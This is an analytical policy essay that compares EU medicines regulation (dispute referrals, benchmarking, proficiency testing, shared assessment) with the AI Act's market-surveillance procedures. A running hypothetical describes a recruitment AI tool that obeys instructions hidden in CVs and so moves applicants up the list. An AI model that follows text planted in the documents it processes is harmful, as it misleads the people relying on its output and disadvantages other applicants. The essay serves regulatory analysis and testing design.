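The committee blamed the failed result on the size of the studies. Fairmed had not designed them to split absorption into two periods, and melatonin levels vary a lot within the same person because the body also makes the hormone itself. The effect of a small study is easy to calculate. Regulators normally want the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between copy and original to lie between 80% and 125%. If the study measures the two as exactly equal, the interval runs from e^(−w) to e^w, where

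w = t × s × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of volunteers, each of whom takes both medicines, s is the variation within one person, and t is about 1.7. If s is 0.47, meaning that readings in the same person vary by about 50%, the interval with 20 volunteers is 77% to 130%, so a perfect copy fails. With 80 volunteers it is 88% to 113%, and the copy passes.

The two inspectors with 100 prompts each had the same problem. Sweden's objection was still reasonable, because the company chooses how many volunteers to recruit. If regulators always excused a failed result because the study was small, companies would have little reason to run larger ones. A bigger study would have been better evidence than either agency's judgment, but it would have taken much longer than four months.

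### How often countries disagree

Ebbers and colleagues counted 10,392 procedures from 2006 to 2013. Countries referred 377 of them (3.6%) to the coordination group, which settled 272 by consensus and sent the other 105 to the EU committee.

The group's consensus was usually favourable, with 239 of the 272 medicines getting their licence. Of the 105 that went further, 68 got a licence and 37, about a third, did not. In total, 70 medicines were refused or withdrawn after a dispute, or about seven in every 1,000 procedures.

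Some objections succeeded much more often than others.

| Main objection | Disputes | Share that ended without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 33% |
| Equivalence to the original medicine | 64 | 33% |
| Balance of benefits and risks | 83 | 10% |
| Quality or manufacturing | 38 | 8% |
| Wording, rules or procedure | 40 | 5% |
| Several of these | 88 | 17% |

An agency that found a gap in the evidence was about three times as likely to stop the medicine as one that weighed the same benefits and risks more cautiously. Something similar may happen with AI. It should be easier for Portugal to show that Poland's test of the recruitment tool counted harmless answers as failures than to show that Poland is too strict.

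The table also suggests that countries interpret the rule on refusals loosely. Forty disputes were about regulatory or procedural points, including 30 about the wording of the product information. Few of the 40 can have involved a serious risk to public health.

### Why disputes became rarer

The share of procedures that led to a referral fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. The number of referrals dropped from 86 to 20, although, judging by the percentages, the number of procedures roughly doubled, from about 590 to 1,250. Most of the drop came between 2008 and 2010, with 93 referrals in 2007, 84 in 2008, 44 in 2009 and 15 in 2010. The number never went below 15 after that.

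Ebbers and colleagues think that companies learned from experience which studies led to trouble, and that agencies got better at settling objections before a formal dispute. That is plausible, but gradual learning doesn't explain very well why referrals halved two years in a row and then stopped falling. The Commission also published a guideline in 2006 on what counts as a serious risk to public health. Referrals went up the year after, and Ebbers and colleagues found that the guideline's meaning was still uncertain, so it may have needed a few years to take effect.

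A less comforting explanation is that disagreements became harder to see. Public records leave out applications that companies withdraw early, before day 90 in mutual recognition or day 120 in the decentralised procedure. In the survey of companies, applicants had withdrawn from at least one country in 20 of the 208 procedures, and 19 of those 20 still ended with licences elsewhere. If Poland objects and the company withdraws its application there, the Polish and Portuguese agencies still disagree, but there is no referral to count.

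The survey doesn't show whether withdrawals became more common over time. If companies had increasingly withdrawn their weakest applications, those that went to referral should have failed less often. Instead, 16% of them failed in 2006 and 30% in 2013, although the second figure is only six out of 20. This is weak evidence against the theory, because agencies may have been settling the easy disputes informally at the same time, leaving the harder ones for referral.

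Countries referred 10.5% of applications with a full set of the company's own studies but only 3.1% of those for generics. The mix of medicines changed little over the eight years, though, so it can't explain the fall.

### Consulting others before anyone has committed

Mutual recognition was the more common procedure in 2006 and 2007, and the decentralised procedure was more common from 2008. Countries referred 8.6% of mutual recognition cases (242 of 2,822) and 1.8% of decentralised ones (135 of 7,570).

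This may be evidence for consulting early. In mutual recognition, the lead agency has already issued a licence and may be reluctant to change the product information it approved, while in the decentralised procedure it has only a draft to defend. But mutual recognition was also concentrated in the years when all disputes were more common, and Ebbers and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects with their data.

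The published totals allow a rough check of whether the choice of procedure mattered. The referral rate for both procedures together fell from 7.2% in 2006–2009 to 1.1% in 2010–2013. If the procedure made no difference, the rate for mutual recognition would have been about 7.2% even if all its cases had come in the first four years. It was 8.6%, so the procedure probably did matter. But the change of procedure can't fully explain the drop. If each procedure had always had its average rate, the overall rate could never have been higher than 8.6%, and in 2006 it was 14.5%.

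Companies also have less to lose by withdrawing an application when no country has issued a licence yet, so some applications that would have led to disputes in the decentralised procedure were probably withdrawn first. Early consultation probably still reduces disputes, but by less than the fivefold gap suggests.

The competition authorities in the Booking.com case also talked to one another from the start, but they still disagreed. Medicines agencies have a stronger reason to agree, because each can refuse only on one narrow ground and will lose control of the case if it holds out.

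Disputes that reach the EU committee have since become rare. Ebbers and colleagues counted 105 in eight years, or about 13 a year. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) list only one for 2025, the Melatomed case, although more than 1,300 procedures had begun the year before. The list leaves out disputes that the coordination group settled, so agencies may still disagree more often than it shows.

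A new EU medicines law will shorten the timetable. It enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The other countries will have 60 days to approve the lead country's assessment on either route, according to Mondaq's *EU regulatory reform for medicinal products*, a summary from before the final vote. With less time, agencies may accept more assessments without reading them, or object as a precaution.

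### A Polish ban, step by step

Under the AI Act, a dispute can begin only after an authority has acted. The *Article 79* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the rules for systems that put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Suppose the recruitment tool goes on sale in January 2028, after the high-risk rules start to apply, and Poland's authority finds that the tool follows instructions hidden in CVs.

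| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2028 | Poland finds a breach, orders the provider to fix it, and tells the Commission and the other countries |
| 27 March | The longest possible deadline for the fix, 15 working days, runs out |
| 3 April | Poland provisionally bans the tool and notifies the others |
| 3 July | Last day for objections |
| 3 October | Last day for the Commission's decision, if anyone has objected |

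Poland's notice must identify the tool and its supply chain, describe the breach and the risk, and include the provider's arguments. It must also state whether the cause is a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a breach of the transparency rules or a gap in the technical standards.

Suppose Portugal has tested the same version and found no problem, and objects on 12 June. The Commission then consults Poland and the provider and decides whether the ban was justified. If it was, all member states must restrict the tool. If it wasn't, Poland must lift the ban. The European Commission's *Article 81* page sets out these rules and a six-month deadline for the decision. The deadline runs from Poland's notice, so an objection on the last day allowed leaves the Commission only three months.

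The tool stays on sale in Portugal during the dispute. If it processes 1,000 applications a day there and 1% contain hidden text, about 1,830 applicants will have moved up the list between the Polish ban and 3 October.

Prohibited practices have shorter deadlines, 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision. Until the high-risk rules start, they are the only grounds on which authorities could use the procedure against a system's design. If Poland banned the photo editor for producing intimate images and notified the other countries on 1 February 2027, they could object until 3 March and the Commission would have to decide by 2 April.

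The medical device would normally fall under the procedure in device law. Countries have two months to object, and if the Commission hasn't decided after eight months, the ban counts as justified. Article 81 of the AI Act has no such default, so if the Commission misses its deadline, Poland's ban and Portugal's refusal to follow it could both continue.

Under the medicines procedure, national agencies first try to settle disputes among themselves in the coordination group. They settled 72% there, and only the rest needed an EU decision. The AI Act has no such step, so an objection goes straight to the Commission. The AI Board could offer to mediate first, but the six-month period would keep running.

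Giving the decision to the Commission avoids one kind of deadlock. For genetically modified food, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk, and civil servants from the member states then vote on the product. Chatzopoulou and colleagues describe how these votes often end without a majority either way, even after a favourable scientific opinion. They think medicines avoid this partly because national experts take part in the scientific assessment. Public hostility to modified food is probably a bigger reason for the difference, and some AI systems, such as facial recognition, could meet similar hostility.

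### What silence does

If nobody objects to the Polish ban by 3 July, it legally counts as justified, and the other 26 countries must take appropriate restrictive measures without delay. The provider can still appeal the decision. This means a single national authority can take a product off the whole EU market even if no other authority has examined it.

This makes the procedure fast when the ban is right. When it is wrong, someone has to notice. Suppose an authority that looks into a mistaken ban has an even chance of spotting the mistake. If each of the 26 has a 10% chance of looking into it, the chance that at least one objects is

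1 − 0.95^26 ≈ 74%

If each has only a 2% chance of looking, this falls to 23%. The Commission can also challenge the ban, which helps, but many national authorities barely exist so far, and a country without one is unlikely to object.

### Nobody can object to a decision not to act

Now suppose Portugal tests the tool first, finds that it resists hidden text and closes the case. Because Portugal has taken no measure, it has nothing to notify and Poland has nothing to object to. If Portugal is wrong, Article 81 provides no direct way to correct the mistake.

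A medicine needs approval before it goes on sale. Other countries can contest the lead country's approval, but if the lead country refuses, there is no dispute between countries to refer. The AI Act has the opposite gap, because most AI systems need no approval and countries can contest only a restriction. In both fields, countries can contest only decisions that change a product's access to the market. Other EU systems allow wider review. Under the GDPR, authorities can object to a draft decision that finds no breach, and the Commission can veto a telecoms regulator's finding that a company has no market power.

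The gap has a different effect depending on how many authorities test. Take a tool that should pass, because it obeys hidden text in 4% of cases and the limit is 5%. An authority that runs 100 prompts has a 21% chance of wrongly failing it. If five authorities test it independently, the chance that at least one fails it is

1 − 0.79^5 ≈ 70%

When one national authority bans an AI tool, the ban spreads to the whole EU unless someone objects. If many authorities test the tool, the strictest one, or one that gets a bad result by chance, therefore tends to decide the outcome. The tool stays on sale everywhere if no authority tests it, or if the only one that does is lenient.

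The four authorities that passed the tool can guard against a mistaken ban by objecting and sending in their results. The Commission would then have results from 500 prompts, which give a much better estimate than the 100 behind the ban. This works only if authorities keep records of the systems they have cleared.

### Ways of challenging inaction

If Poland thinks Portugal has judged an AI tool too leniently, its best response is to open its own case. If Poland then bans the tool, Portugal must either restrict it too or object and defend its decision before the Commission. Poland can therefore get Portugal's decision not to act reviewed, provided that the tool is on sale in Poland and Poland has the staff to test it. A tool sold only in Portugal would not be reviewed this way.

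Article 80 covers providers that wrongly claim an exemption from the high-risk rules. Suppose Portugal accepts that a CV-summarising tool is exempt. Poland can disagree and order the provider to comply. If the provider doesn't, Poland can restrict the tool and start the procedure described above. But again, nobody can contest Portugal's acceptance of the exemption.

Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. If an authority finds that the recruitment tool meets every requirement but harms a group of applicants nobody had thought to test for, it can order the provider to remove the risk, and must immediately tell the Commission and the other countries. The Commission then reviews the order even if no country objects, which is an improvement on Article 81, but it has no fixed deadline and can't begin its review until an authority has acted.

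Poland could also use the EU's general law on market surveillance, which lets one authority ask another to enforce the rules against a company in the other's territory. The other authority must respond but can refuse on certain grounds. A request to the AI Office would not help with this tool, because such requests cover only systems the AI Office supervises itself.

All of these need an authority that is willing to act, and most need one that is ready to ban the product. Medicines regulators can raise a question without banning anything, as Denmark did when it asked for a review of semaglutide. Of the ten EU-level reviews of human medicines that EMA lists for 2025, nine were about medicines already on the market, and only Melatomed began as a licensing dispute.

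AI authorities could have a similar procedure. Poland could send its test results to the AI Board and ask for an opinion on whether the tool should stay on sale, and Portugal would have to explain why it cleared the tool. Making the opinion binding would require a change in the law. It would also require a limit on referrals, such as a rule that an authority must test the system itself first, because otherwise authorities might refer every difficult case.

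### Safeguard clauses in older product law

The procedure in Articles 79 to 81 is modeled on the safeguard clauses that the EU has long used for products such as machinery and toys. The number of times countries have used these clauses is uncertain because the notices are filed under many separate laws. A low number of disputes would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that national bans were nearly always right or that other authorities seldom read the notices.

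In January 2012 the Commission required every member state to ban flail attachments for hand-held brush cutters, after accepting a national ban on one such product. The law on machinery let it extend the ban to other products that posed the same danger, but Article 81 of the AI Act covers only "the AI system concerned". If the Commission upheld Poland's ban, a rival recruitment tool built on the same model, with the same weakness to hidden text, could stay on sale until an authority opened a separate case against it.

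## Peer review of national authorities

A dispute procedure covers only contested verdicts. Peer review, in which experts from other authorities examine one authority's work, can also find mistakes that nobody has noticed, such as Portugal clearing a recruitment tool that follows instructions in hidden text. Regulators use the term for four different activities, and whether a review finds such mistakes depends on what the reviewers examine.

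| What the reviewers do | Example | What this can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the authority's organisation | Benchmarking of medicines agencies | Too few staff, missing procedures, delays | Wrong verdicts from a well-run office |
| Re-examine closed cases | A crypto licence in Malta | Weak reasoning and leniency, including in decisions not to act | Whether other authorities would have done better |
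| Comment on a live case | BEREC's opinions on telecoms drafts | A draft that is out of line with other countries | Cases that never produce a draft |
| Test the authority's laboratory | Samples sent to medicines laboratories | Measurement errors, even those that all laboratories share | Disagreement about where the limit should be |

### How medicines agencies score one another

Medicines agencies have visited one another since 2005 under the Benchmarking of European Medicines Agencies programme (BEMA). HMA, the network of the agencies' directors, runs the programme. An agency first assesses itself, then trained volunteers from other agencies visit, interview its staff and score it.

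Three assessors, from Poland, Hungary and Germany, carried out Finland's latest review. They received the self-assessment at the end of August 2023 and held three days of interviews in November, according to *The Benchmarking process of the European Medicines Agency Network inspires improvement*, an account by Fimea, the Finnish agency under review. They scored 12 areas, such as staffing, risk management and scientific decision-making, which the programme divides into 40 sub-sections.

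The scores run from 1 to 5 and describe how mature a process is. *Development of a self-assessment/benchmarking tool for regulators of veterinary medicines* (Joseph, Borriello and colleagues, 2025) lists the levels as no formal approach, a reactive approach, a stable formal system, an emphasis on continuous improvement, and best-in-class performance. On this scale, an AI authority that tested systems only after newspaper reports would presumably get a 2, and one with a written testing plan would get a 3, even if the plan called for testing medical devices only with English instructions.

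Some agencies announce their average scores. The Danish figures below come from the Danish Medicines Agency (2018) and the Slovenian ones from JAZMP's *Benchmarking of European Medicines Agencies* (2024). A dash means the agency's announcement gives no score for that round.

| Agency | Round 1 (2005–06) | Round 2 (2008–11) | Round 3 (2012–14) | Round 4 (2016–18) | Round 5 (from 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
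| Finland | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Denmark | – | – | 3.9 | 4.5 | – |
| Slovenia | – | – | – | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The scores have mostly risen, but the agencies may have improved less than their scores. HMA revised the questionnaire between rounds and introduced flexible criteria for some indicators in the fifth. Agencies also get better at writing self-assessments, and those with poor scores have little reason to announce them. Still, scores don't rise for every agency. In the fourth round, Finland's fell while Denmark's rose.

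Random error in single scores probably doesn't explain Finland's fall from 3.6 to 3.2. If each of about 40 scores is typically off by 0.7, their average is typically off by about 0.11 (0.7 / √40), and the difference between two visits' averages by about 0.16. Every visit has a new team of assessors, and a stricter team could explain the fall because it would lower all the scores together.

BEMA assessors look at how an agency reaches scientific decisions, but they don't check the decisions themselves or whether another agency would have reached the same ones. HMA calls BEMA "not an audit" and says that the scores are not meant for ranking agencies. France and Spain agreed on only a third of the safety communications that Zeitoun and colleagues compared. Both agencies could have scored well for drug safety in those years, because neither agency's score depends on what the other does.

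Outside reviewers have not filled this gap. In 2024 the World Health Organization assessed the medicines regulators of 30 European countries as a single network. According to its *Performance Evaluation Summary Report*, WHO worked from a self-assessment coordinated by BEMA's steering group, checked 45 of the 268 indicators in its benchmarking tool, and held three online meetings. It also asked every national authority for documents on at least one indicator. The network met every indicator, which is reassuring about the network as a whole but doesn't show whether any two of its agencies would judge the same medicine alike.

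### Samples with a known answer

Official medicines laboratories, which check the quality of medicines on sale, are tested more directly. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines (EDQM), part of the Council of Europe, organises proficiency tests for them to make their results comparable, as EDQM's *A European Scheme Open to the General European OMCLs Network* explains.

Each laboratory uses its routine method. The test covers every step from receiving the sample to filling in the report (GMP Compliance's *EDQM publishes Guidance for root-cause Analysis of non-satisfactory external Quality Assessment Results*), so a laboratory that measures correctly but copies the number wrongly rightly fails. EDQM ran ten of these studies in 2023, five of them biological (EDQM's *Quality & use of medicines*). The plans for 2025 included measuring acidity, timing how fast tablets dissolve and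 detecting the hepatitis C virus (EDQM's *List of Proficiency Testing Scheme (PTS) Studies planned for 2025*).

The usual score for a measurement is

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / allowed spread

Suppose a tablet contains 50 mg of a drug and the allowed spread is 1 mg. A laboratory that reports 51.5 mg has a z-score of 1.5, and one that reports 53.5 mg has a z-score of 3.5. By convention, scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, and scores above 3 or below −3 are not.

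EDQM does not seem to publish how the medicines laboratories perform, but results exist for a related field. *Proficiency test on the determination of polyethylene and polybutylene terephthalate cyclic oligomers* covers substances that can leak from plastic packaging into food. Thirty-six official laboratories from 26 countries signed up, 34 reported results for all the substances, and most scored satisfactorily.

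One laboratory seems to have overstated its own uncertainty. The organisers' second score takes reported uncertainty into account, so a laboratory can pass by overstating it. Similarly, an AI authority could avoid mistakes on borderline tools by calling them all inconclusive. A proficiency test for AI authorities should therefore count unhelpful answers as well as mistakes.

In a proficiency test for AI, the sample would be a system with a planted flaw, such as the medical device that obeys stray instructions in Greek. The AI institutes' joint exercises had no such sample, so nobody knew the true failure rate. However, a proficiency test can't determine where the limit should be.

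### How Malta licensed a crypto firm

In 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU agency that coordinates national financial regulators, reviewed an actual decision. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, a firm that trades crypto-assets or holds them for customers needs a licence from only one national regulator, and that licence is valid across the EU.

Malta's regulator, the MFSA, licensed OKX and Crypto.com on 27 January 2025, within weeks of the rules taking effect. It had soon issued five licences, behind only Germany with 12 and the Netherlands with 11, according to *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*, an article on the industry news site CoinGeek. The article attributes ESMA's concern mainly to this speed. In April, ESMA's Board of Supervisors, on which the national regulators sit, decided to review how Malta had licensed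 one firm, which ESMA never named (Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations*).

The review committee, made up of staff from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national regulators, found that Malta fully met expectations on staffing and organisation, largely met them on supervision and the use of its powers, and only partially met them on licensing, BusinessNow.mt reported. It gave licensing the lowest grade because several "material issues" were still unresolved when the firm got its licence. The committee concluded that the process "should have been more thorough", CoinGeek reported.

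The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review as confirmation that it was "largely meeting expectations" and did not mention the grade for licensing. It said that regulating crypto firms under Malta's own rules since 2018 had made licensing efficient, and it listed more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties. A regulator that already knows a firm can reasonably license it faster, but neither that experience nor the number of inspections explains why Malta left material questions open.

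The MFSA said it was taking up the recommendations. ESMA also asked the regulators in all other countries to pay attention to certain points when they license crypto firms (Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025)). Only the MFSA, not ESMA, can withdraw the licence. The law that governs ESMA requires a follow-up report two years after a peer review, so one should appear in 2027.

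ESMA examined one Maltese licence and no German or Dutch ones, so it did not establish that Malta was more lenient than its neighbours.

Reviewers of AI authorities could learn more by drawing closed files at random. If Portugal had cleared 400 tools and 8 of those decisions were wrong, a sample of 20 files would have only about a 34% chance of including a wrong one. If 80 were wrong, the chance would be about 99%. Random checks would therefore usually expose a careless authority but often miss occasional mistakes.

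### Voluntary reviews under product law

The EU already has a legal basis for peer review of AI authorities. Regulation 2019/1020, its general law on market surveillance, also applies to AI systems, and Article 12 provides for peer reviews of market surveillance authorities "wishing to participate". The Union Product Compliance Network, in which the national authorities and the Commission meet, draws up the method and a rolling plan for these reviews. The reviews cover good practices and the effectiveness of the authorities' work, and the results go back to the network.

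Article 12 doesn't require anyone to publish the results of peer reviews, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any authority has been reviewed. Participation is also voluntary, and an authority with few inspectors and a backlog of complaints has strong reasons not to take part.

Peer review can reach nearly every authority without a legal duty to take part if the heads of the authorities expect it of one another. The heads of the medicines agencies set up BEMA themselves, and its fourth round covered 44 agencies. The work for AI would be modest. A four-year cycle covering the 41 market surveillance authorities that Cabas Arráiz counted would take about ten visits a year. With three assessors spending three days on each visit, as in Finland, that comes to 90 working days a year, plus preparation.

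### What the AI Board compares

Authorities that police the same type of product already meet in EU-wide administrative cooperation groups. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, ask whether each of the Act's new areas, such as recruitment, will get its own group. The Act gives the role to a single standing sub-group of the AI Board, which has to cover everything from exam scoring to border control. Its members will need a lot of help from agencies in their own countries. In Ireland alone, Lewis and colleagues counted ten agencies and departments that enforce the product laws in Annex I, and nine bodies that protect fundamental rights.

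The Board's published records mostly describe members sharing information. In March 2025 members discussed how each country was organising enforcement, complained about the shortage of technical experts and wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025). A year later they exchanged examples of good practice from regulatory sandboxes (European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026)). In June 2026 they discussed progress in setting up market surveillance authorities, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. In November they shared experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices, as Uuk reported.

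None of these accounts mentions authorities comparing their verdicts on the same system, partly because there are few verdicts to compare. There could be some, though, since the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Exchanging good practice is also a poor way to find disagreement, because people tend to present the cases that went well. Outsiders would find any disagreement hard to see, because the minutes record a member's position only if the member asks for it.

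The sub-group on standards has come closer to a real comparison. According to the European Commission, it asked every national delegation where the Act needs more or clearer standards, and each sent one agreed answer. The sub-group on market surveillance could do the same with case files.

### Whether colleagues will criticise colleagues

Reviewers have reasons to be polite. The Polish official who scores Finland this year may have their own agency scored next year, and BEMA's assessors must agree their report with the agency they visited. HMA also keeps the reports anonymous. But confidentiality lets an agency be honest about its problems without fearing bad publicity. Finland's weakest area in 2023 was its process for continuous improvement, which Fimea had already identified in its self-assessment.

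The Malta review was blunter, probably because Malta's decisions affected the other regulators' countries. A firm with a Maltese licence can sell to customers in Germany, so a careless decision in Malta can harm Germans too. This gives reviewers a reason to be thorough, but they can also be biased, since their countries compete to attract the same firms. A committee from several countries, like the one ESMA used, should limit the effect of any one country's interests.

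Another objection is that reviewers study procedures because procedures are easier to judge than decisions, which fairly describes BEMA. This matters less for new authorities, because an office without a technical expert can't reach a sound verdict on an AI system. A review of staffing and procedures would be useful for AI authorities in their first few years. After that, reviewers should spend most of their time on case files.

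Peer reviews also have few direct consequences. After a BEMA visit, Fimea chose which improvements to make and sent an action plan to the programme's secretariat. Reputation partly replaces sanctions. The Danish government wanted its agency to be among the best in Europe, and the health minister publicly celebrated its score of 4.5. Medicines agencies also compete for applications, so a high score is good advertising. An agency with a low score faces less pressure because it can keep quiet about it. Publishing all the scores would fix that, but might make self-assessments less honest.

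### Ten files, eight authorities

A blind re-assessment would measure agreement between AI authorities directly. Several of them would judge the same files without seeing one another's answers. With eight authorities and ten files, it could work like this:

1. A coordinator who doesn't take part in the judging prepares the files. Each contains the system's description, the test logs and the provider's arguments, without the provider's name. Two files describe systems with a planted flaw, so the right answer is known. About half of the systems should deserve a restriction, because authorities agree too easily on a set in which nearly everything is fine.
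2. Every authority gets the files on the same day and has four weeks. For each system it records a verdict, its reasons and the limit it applied. It can also answer that the evidence is insufficient.
3. The coordinator opens all the answers together and scores them.
4. The authorities read one another's reasons and judge the files again.

If x of the eight authorities would restrict a system and the others would leave it on sale, the share of pairs that agree is

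[x(x − 1) + (8 − x)(7 − x)] / 56

Suppose the first round goes as follows, with no insufficient-evidence answers.

| How the eight authorities split | Files | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 7 to 1 | 2 | 75% |
| 6 to 2 | 2 | 57% |
| 4 to 4 | 2 | 43% |

The average agreement is 75%. If half of the 80 verdicts are restrictions, the agreement expected by chance is 50%. Kappa, in the version for more than two judges, is then (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

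Ten files are too few to rank the authorities. If Poland and Portugal agree on eight of them, their kappa is about 0.6, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 1. After five years of new files, the range would narrow to roughly 0.4 to 0.8 if they kept agreeing at the same rate. In the first year, the useful result is which files the authorities disagreed on and why.

The second round helps show why the authorities disagree. If they split four to four on a file because four of them overlooked a test log in Greek, those four should change their verdict once they read the others' reasons. If they split because four apply a limit of 5% and four a limit of 8%, they will probably all stand by their answers, and the AI Board would know that it needs to give an opinion on the limit.

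This design keeps authorities from agreeing out of politeness, because none of them knows whose verdict it is contradicting. It also tests their judgment rather than their paperwork. It would have consequences if the Board published how the verdicts split on each file, perhaps without naming countries in the first few years.

Comparing authorities' judgments on written files has weaknesses too. Officials who know they are being compared will take more care than usual. Written files don't test whether an authority's laboratory can find a flaw, and an authority that never opens a real case could still do well. If each file takes two working days, the first round will take every authority 20 days, which is a lot for an office with two inspectors. Shorter files on a single question would take less time. The ban on AI that produces intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026, so the authorities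 could start with files about photo editors instead of waiting for the high-risk rules.

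## Pooling scarce technical experts

An office can take part in a blind comparison only if someone there can read a test log, and some AI authorities may have nobody who can. Before the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities, Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, blamed a lack of money, saying "Most member states are almost broke." According to Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*, he also warned that countries were losing needed technical staff to companies that can pay far more.

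Countries that can't hire enough experts can share the ones they have. One country can assess a system for all the others, several can form a mixed team, a standing panel can advise them, or a central laboratory can do the testing.

### How many experts the authorities have

Article 70 of the AI Act requires every national authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Every two years, member states must tell the Commission how much money and staff their authorities have and whether they consider this adequate. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025. The Commission passes them to the AI Board, which can make recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Article 70* page.

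No national staff figures seem to be public, and the first reports would probably be hard to compare anyway. The European Commission asked for these reports in a June 2025 letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its annex has detailed questions about how each country chose and organised its authorities, but only one sentence about resources, with no common unit. One country could count every lawyer who spends a day a week on AI, while another counts only full-time engineers. Most countries had also missed the deadline for naming their authorities, so they had little to count.

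In March 2026, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) still listed limited capacity among the main obstacles to enforcement. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment tools. The most useful figure would be the number of people in each authority who can test an AI system without outside help.

### Four ways to share the work

Suppose each of the 27 countries has two technical experts who work 200 days a year, and a thorough test takes one expert ten days. Each country can then run 40 tests a year, for a total of 1,080. If the countries don't coordinate, they will tend to pick the same well-known products, and in the worst case the 1,080 tests will cover only 40 systems. If they divided up the systems and had two countries test each one, they would cover 540.

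| Arrangement | With the recruitment tool | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country assesses for all | Portugal tests the tool and the others accept its result | Licences for generic medicines | Everyone repeats Portugal's mistakes, and the others get no practice |
| A mixed team assesses | A Portuguese engineer, a Polish lawyer and a Finnish statistician test it together | EMA's multinational teams | Teams take time to assemble, and one member may dominate |
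| A standing panel advises | Poland tests it and asks independent scientists whether its method is sound | The AI Act's Scientific Panel | An authority needs some expertise to ask a good question and use the answer |
| A central laboratory tests | Every authority sends the tool to the same laboratory | The testing structures planned under Article 84 | One method has one set of blind spots |

An office with no engineers benefits more than other offices from a central laboratory or another country's assessment. It still has to decide whether a failure rate of 6% is too high, and that is harder if nobody there has ever measured one.

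### How medicines agencies divide an assessment

National agencies supply most of the people who assess medicines for the European Medicines Agency. Chatzopoulou and colleagues describe how an assessment proceeds:

1. The responsible committee appoints a rapporteur, or lead assessor. For certain procedures it also appoints a co-rapporteur, who writes a second assessment independently of the first.
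2. Each of them works with a team, which can include experts from several countries. A Danish rapporteur could bring in a Czech toxicologist, for example.
3. EMA's secretariat provides technical, scientific and administrative support.
4. The committee discusses the assessment and adopts an opinion.

The teams can draw on a shared register of experts, most of whom the national agencies have nominated. The company applying for the licence pays EMA a fee, and EMA passes part of it to the agencies that did the work. A small agency with one excellent statistician can therefore earn money from that person's work without assessing a whole medicine.

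There is little evidence on which countries do most of this work. The rankings that Portugal and Austria advertise suggest that mid-sized countries can carry a large share, but they cover only nationally licensed medicines, for which companies choose the lead country. For an EU licence, a committee appoints the assessors. Brexit was a rough test of how much the system depended on one large agency. EMA had to find new assessors for more than 370 medicines that the British agencies had been handling. Other countries took over this work, so they evidently had the skills, though this doesn't show whether the new assessors were as good.

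It is also unclear whether smaller agencies gain skill from working with larger ones. A junior assessor who writes one chapter alongside an experienced team presumably learns a lot, but an agency that always writes the same chapter, or mostly accepts what others have written, may lose the ability to notice their mistakes. The rising scores in the agencies' benchmarking programme don't resolve the question, because they measure procedures rather than skill. A better check would be to have a small agency independently assess an old application every few years and compare its conclusion with the original decision.

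New AI authorities have little expertise and could fail to develop any. If the same three or four countries lead every shared investigation, the others will still depend on them in ten years. Adding one person from an inexperienced authority to each team would be an easy precaution.

### What a fifth opinion adds

Pooling is also supposed to make verdicts more accurate, and how far it does depends on whether the assessors make the same mistakes. Suppose several equally good assessors each estimate how often the recruitment tool obeys hidden text. Each estimate is typically off by σ. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. If k assessors average their estimates, the variance of the remaining error (its typical size, squared) is

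σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The second part of the formula is scatter, which shrinks as more assessors join, and the first is shared error, which does not. If σ is 4 percentage points and there are five assessors, the results are:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Typical difference between two assessors | Typical error of the five-person average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 4.0 points | 3.1 points |
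| 0.9 | 1.8 points | 3.8 points |

Five assessors with independent errors cut the typical error to 45% of one assessor's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to about 77%, and all 27 authorities together would cut it only to 72%. Two assessors with independent errors do slightly better than those 27, at 71%.

As the correlation rises, the assessors agree more and their average becomes less accurate. A regulator who measured success only by agreement would prefer the five assessors in the bottom row, even though their average is off by more than twice as much as the top row's.

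Several sensible habits raise the correlation. If all five assessors fill in the same template, they all skip whatever it leaves out, and if they took the same course, they will try the same attacks. Shared evidence is probably the biggest problem, because if all five read the provider's own test logs, they all miss whatever those tests missed. Medicines assessment has the same weakness, since the rapporteur and co-rapporteur work independently but read the same company's studies. Uuk reported that in November 2026 three civil society organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what model companies declare about themselves, such as evaluation results.

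Training and templates are still worth having, because they also make each assessor more accurate. Suppose untrained assessors are typically off by 8 points, with independent errors, and a shared course halves that to 4 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. The typical error in the average of five assessors' scores then falls only from 3.6 points to 3.1, while a single assessor's falls from 8 to 4. Joint training therefore helps most where a single authority tests the system, which is probably the usual situation under the AI Act.

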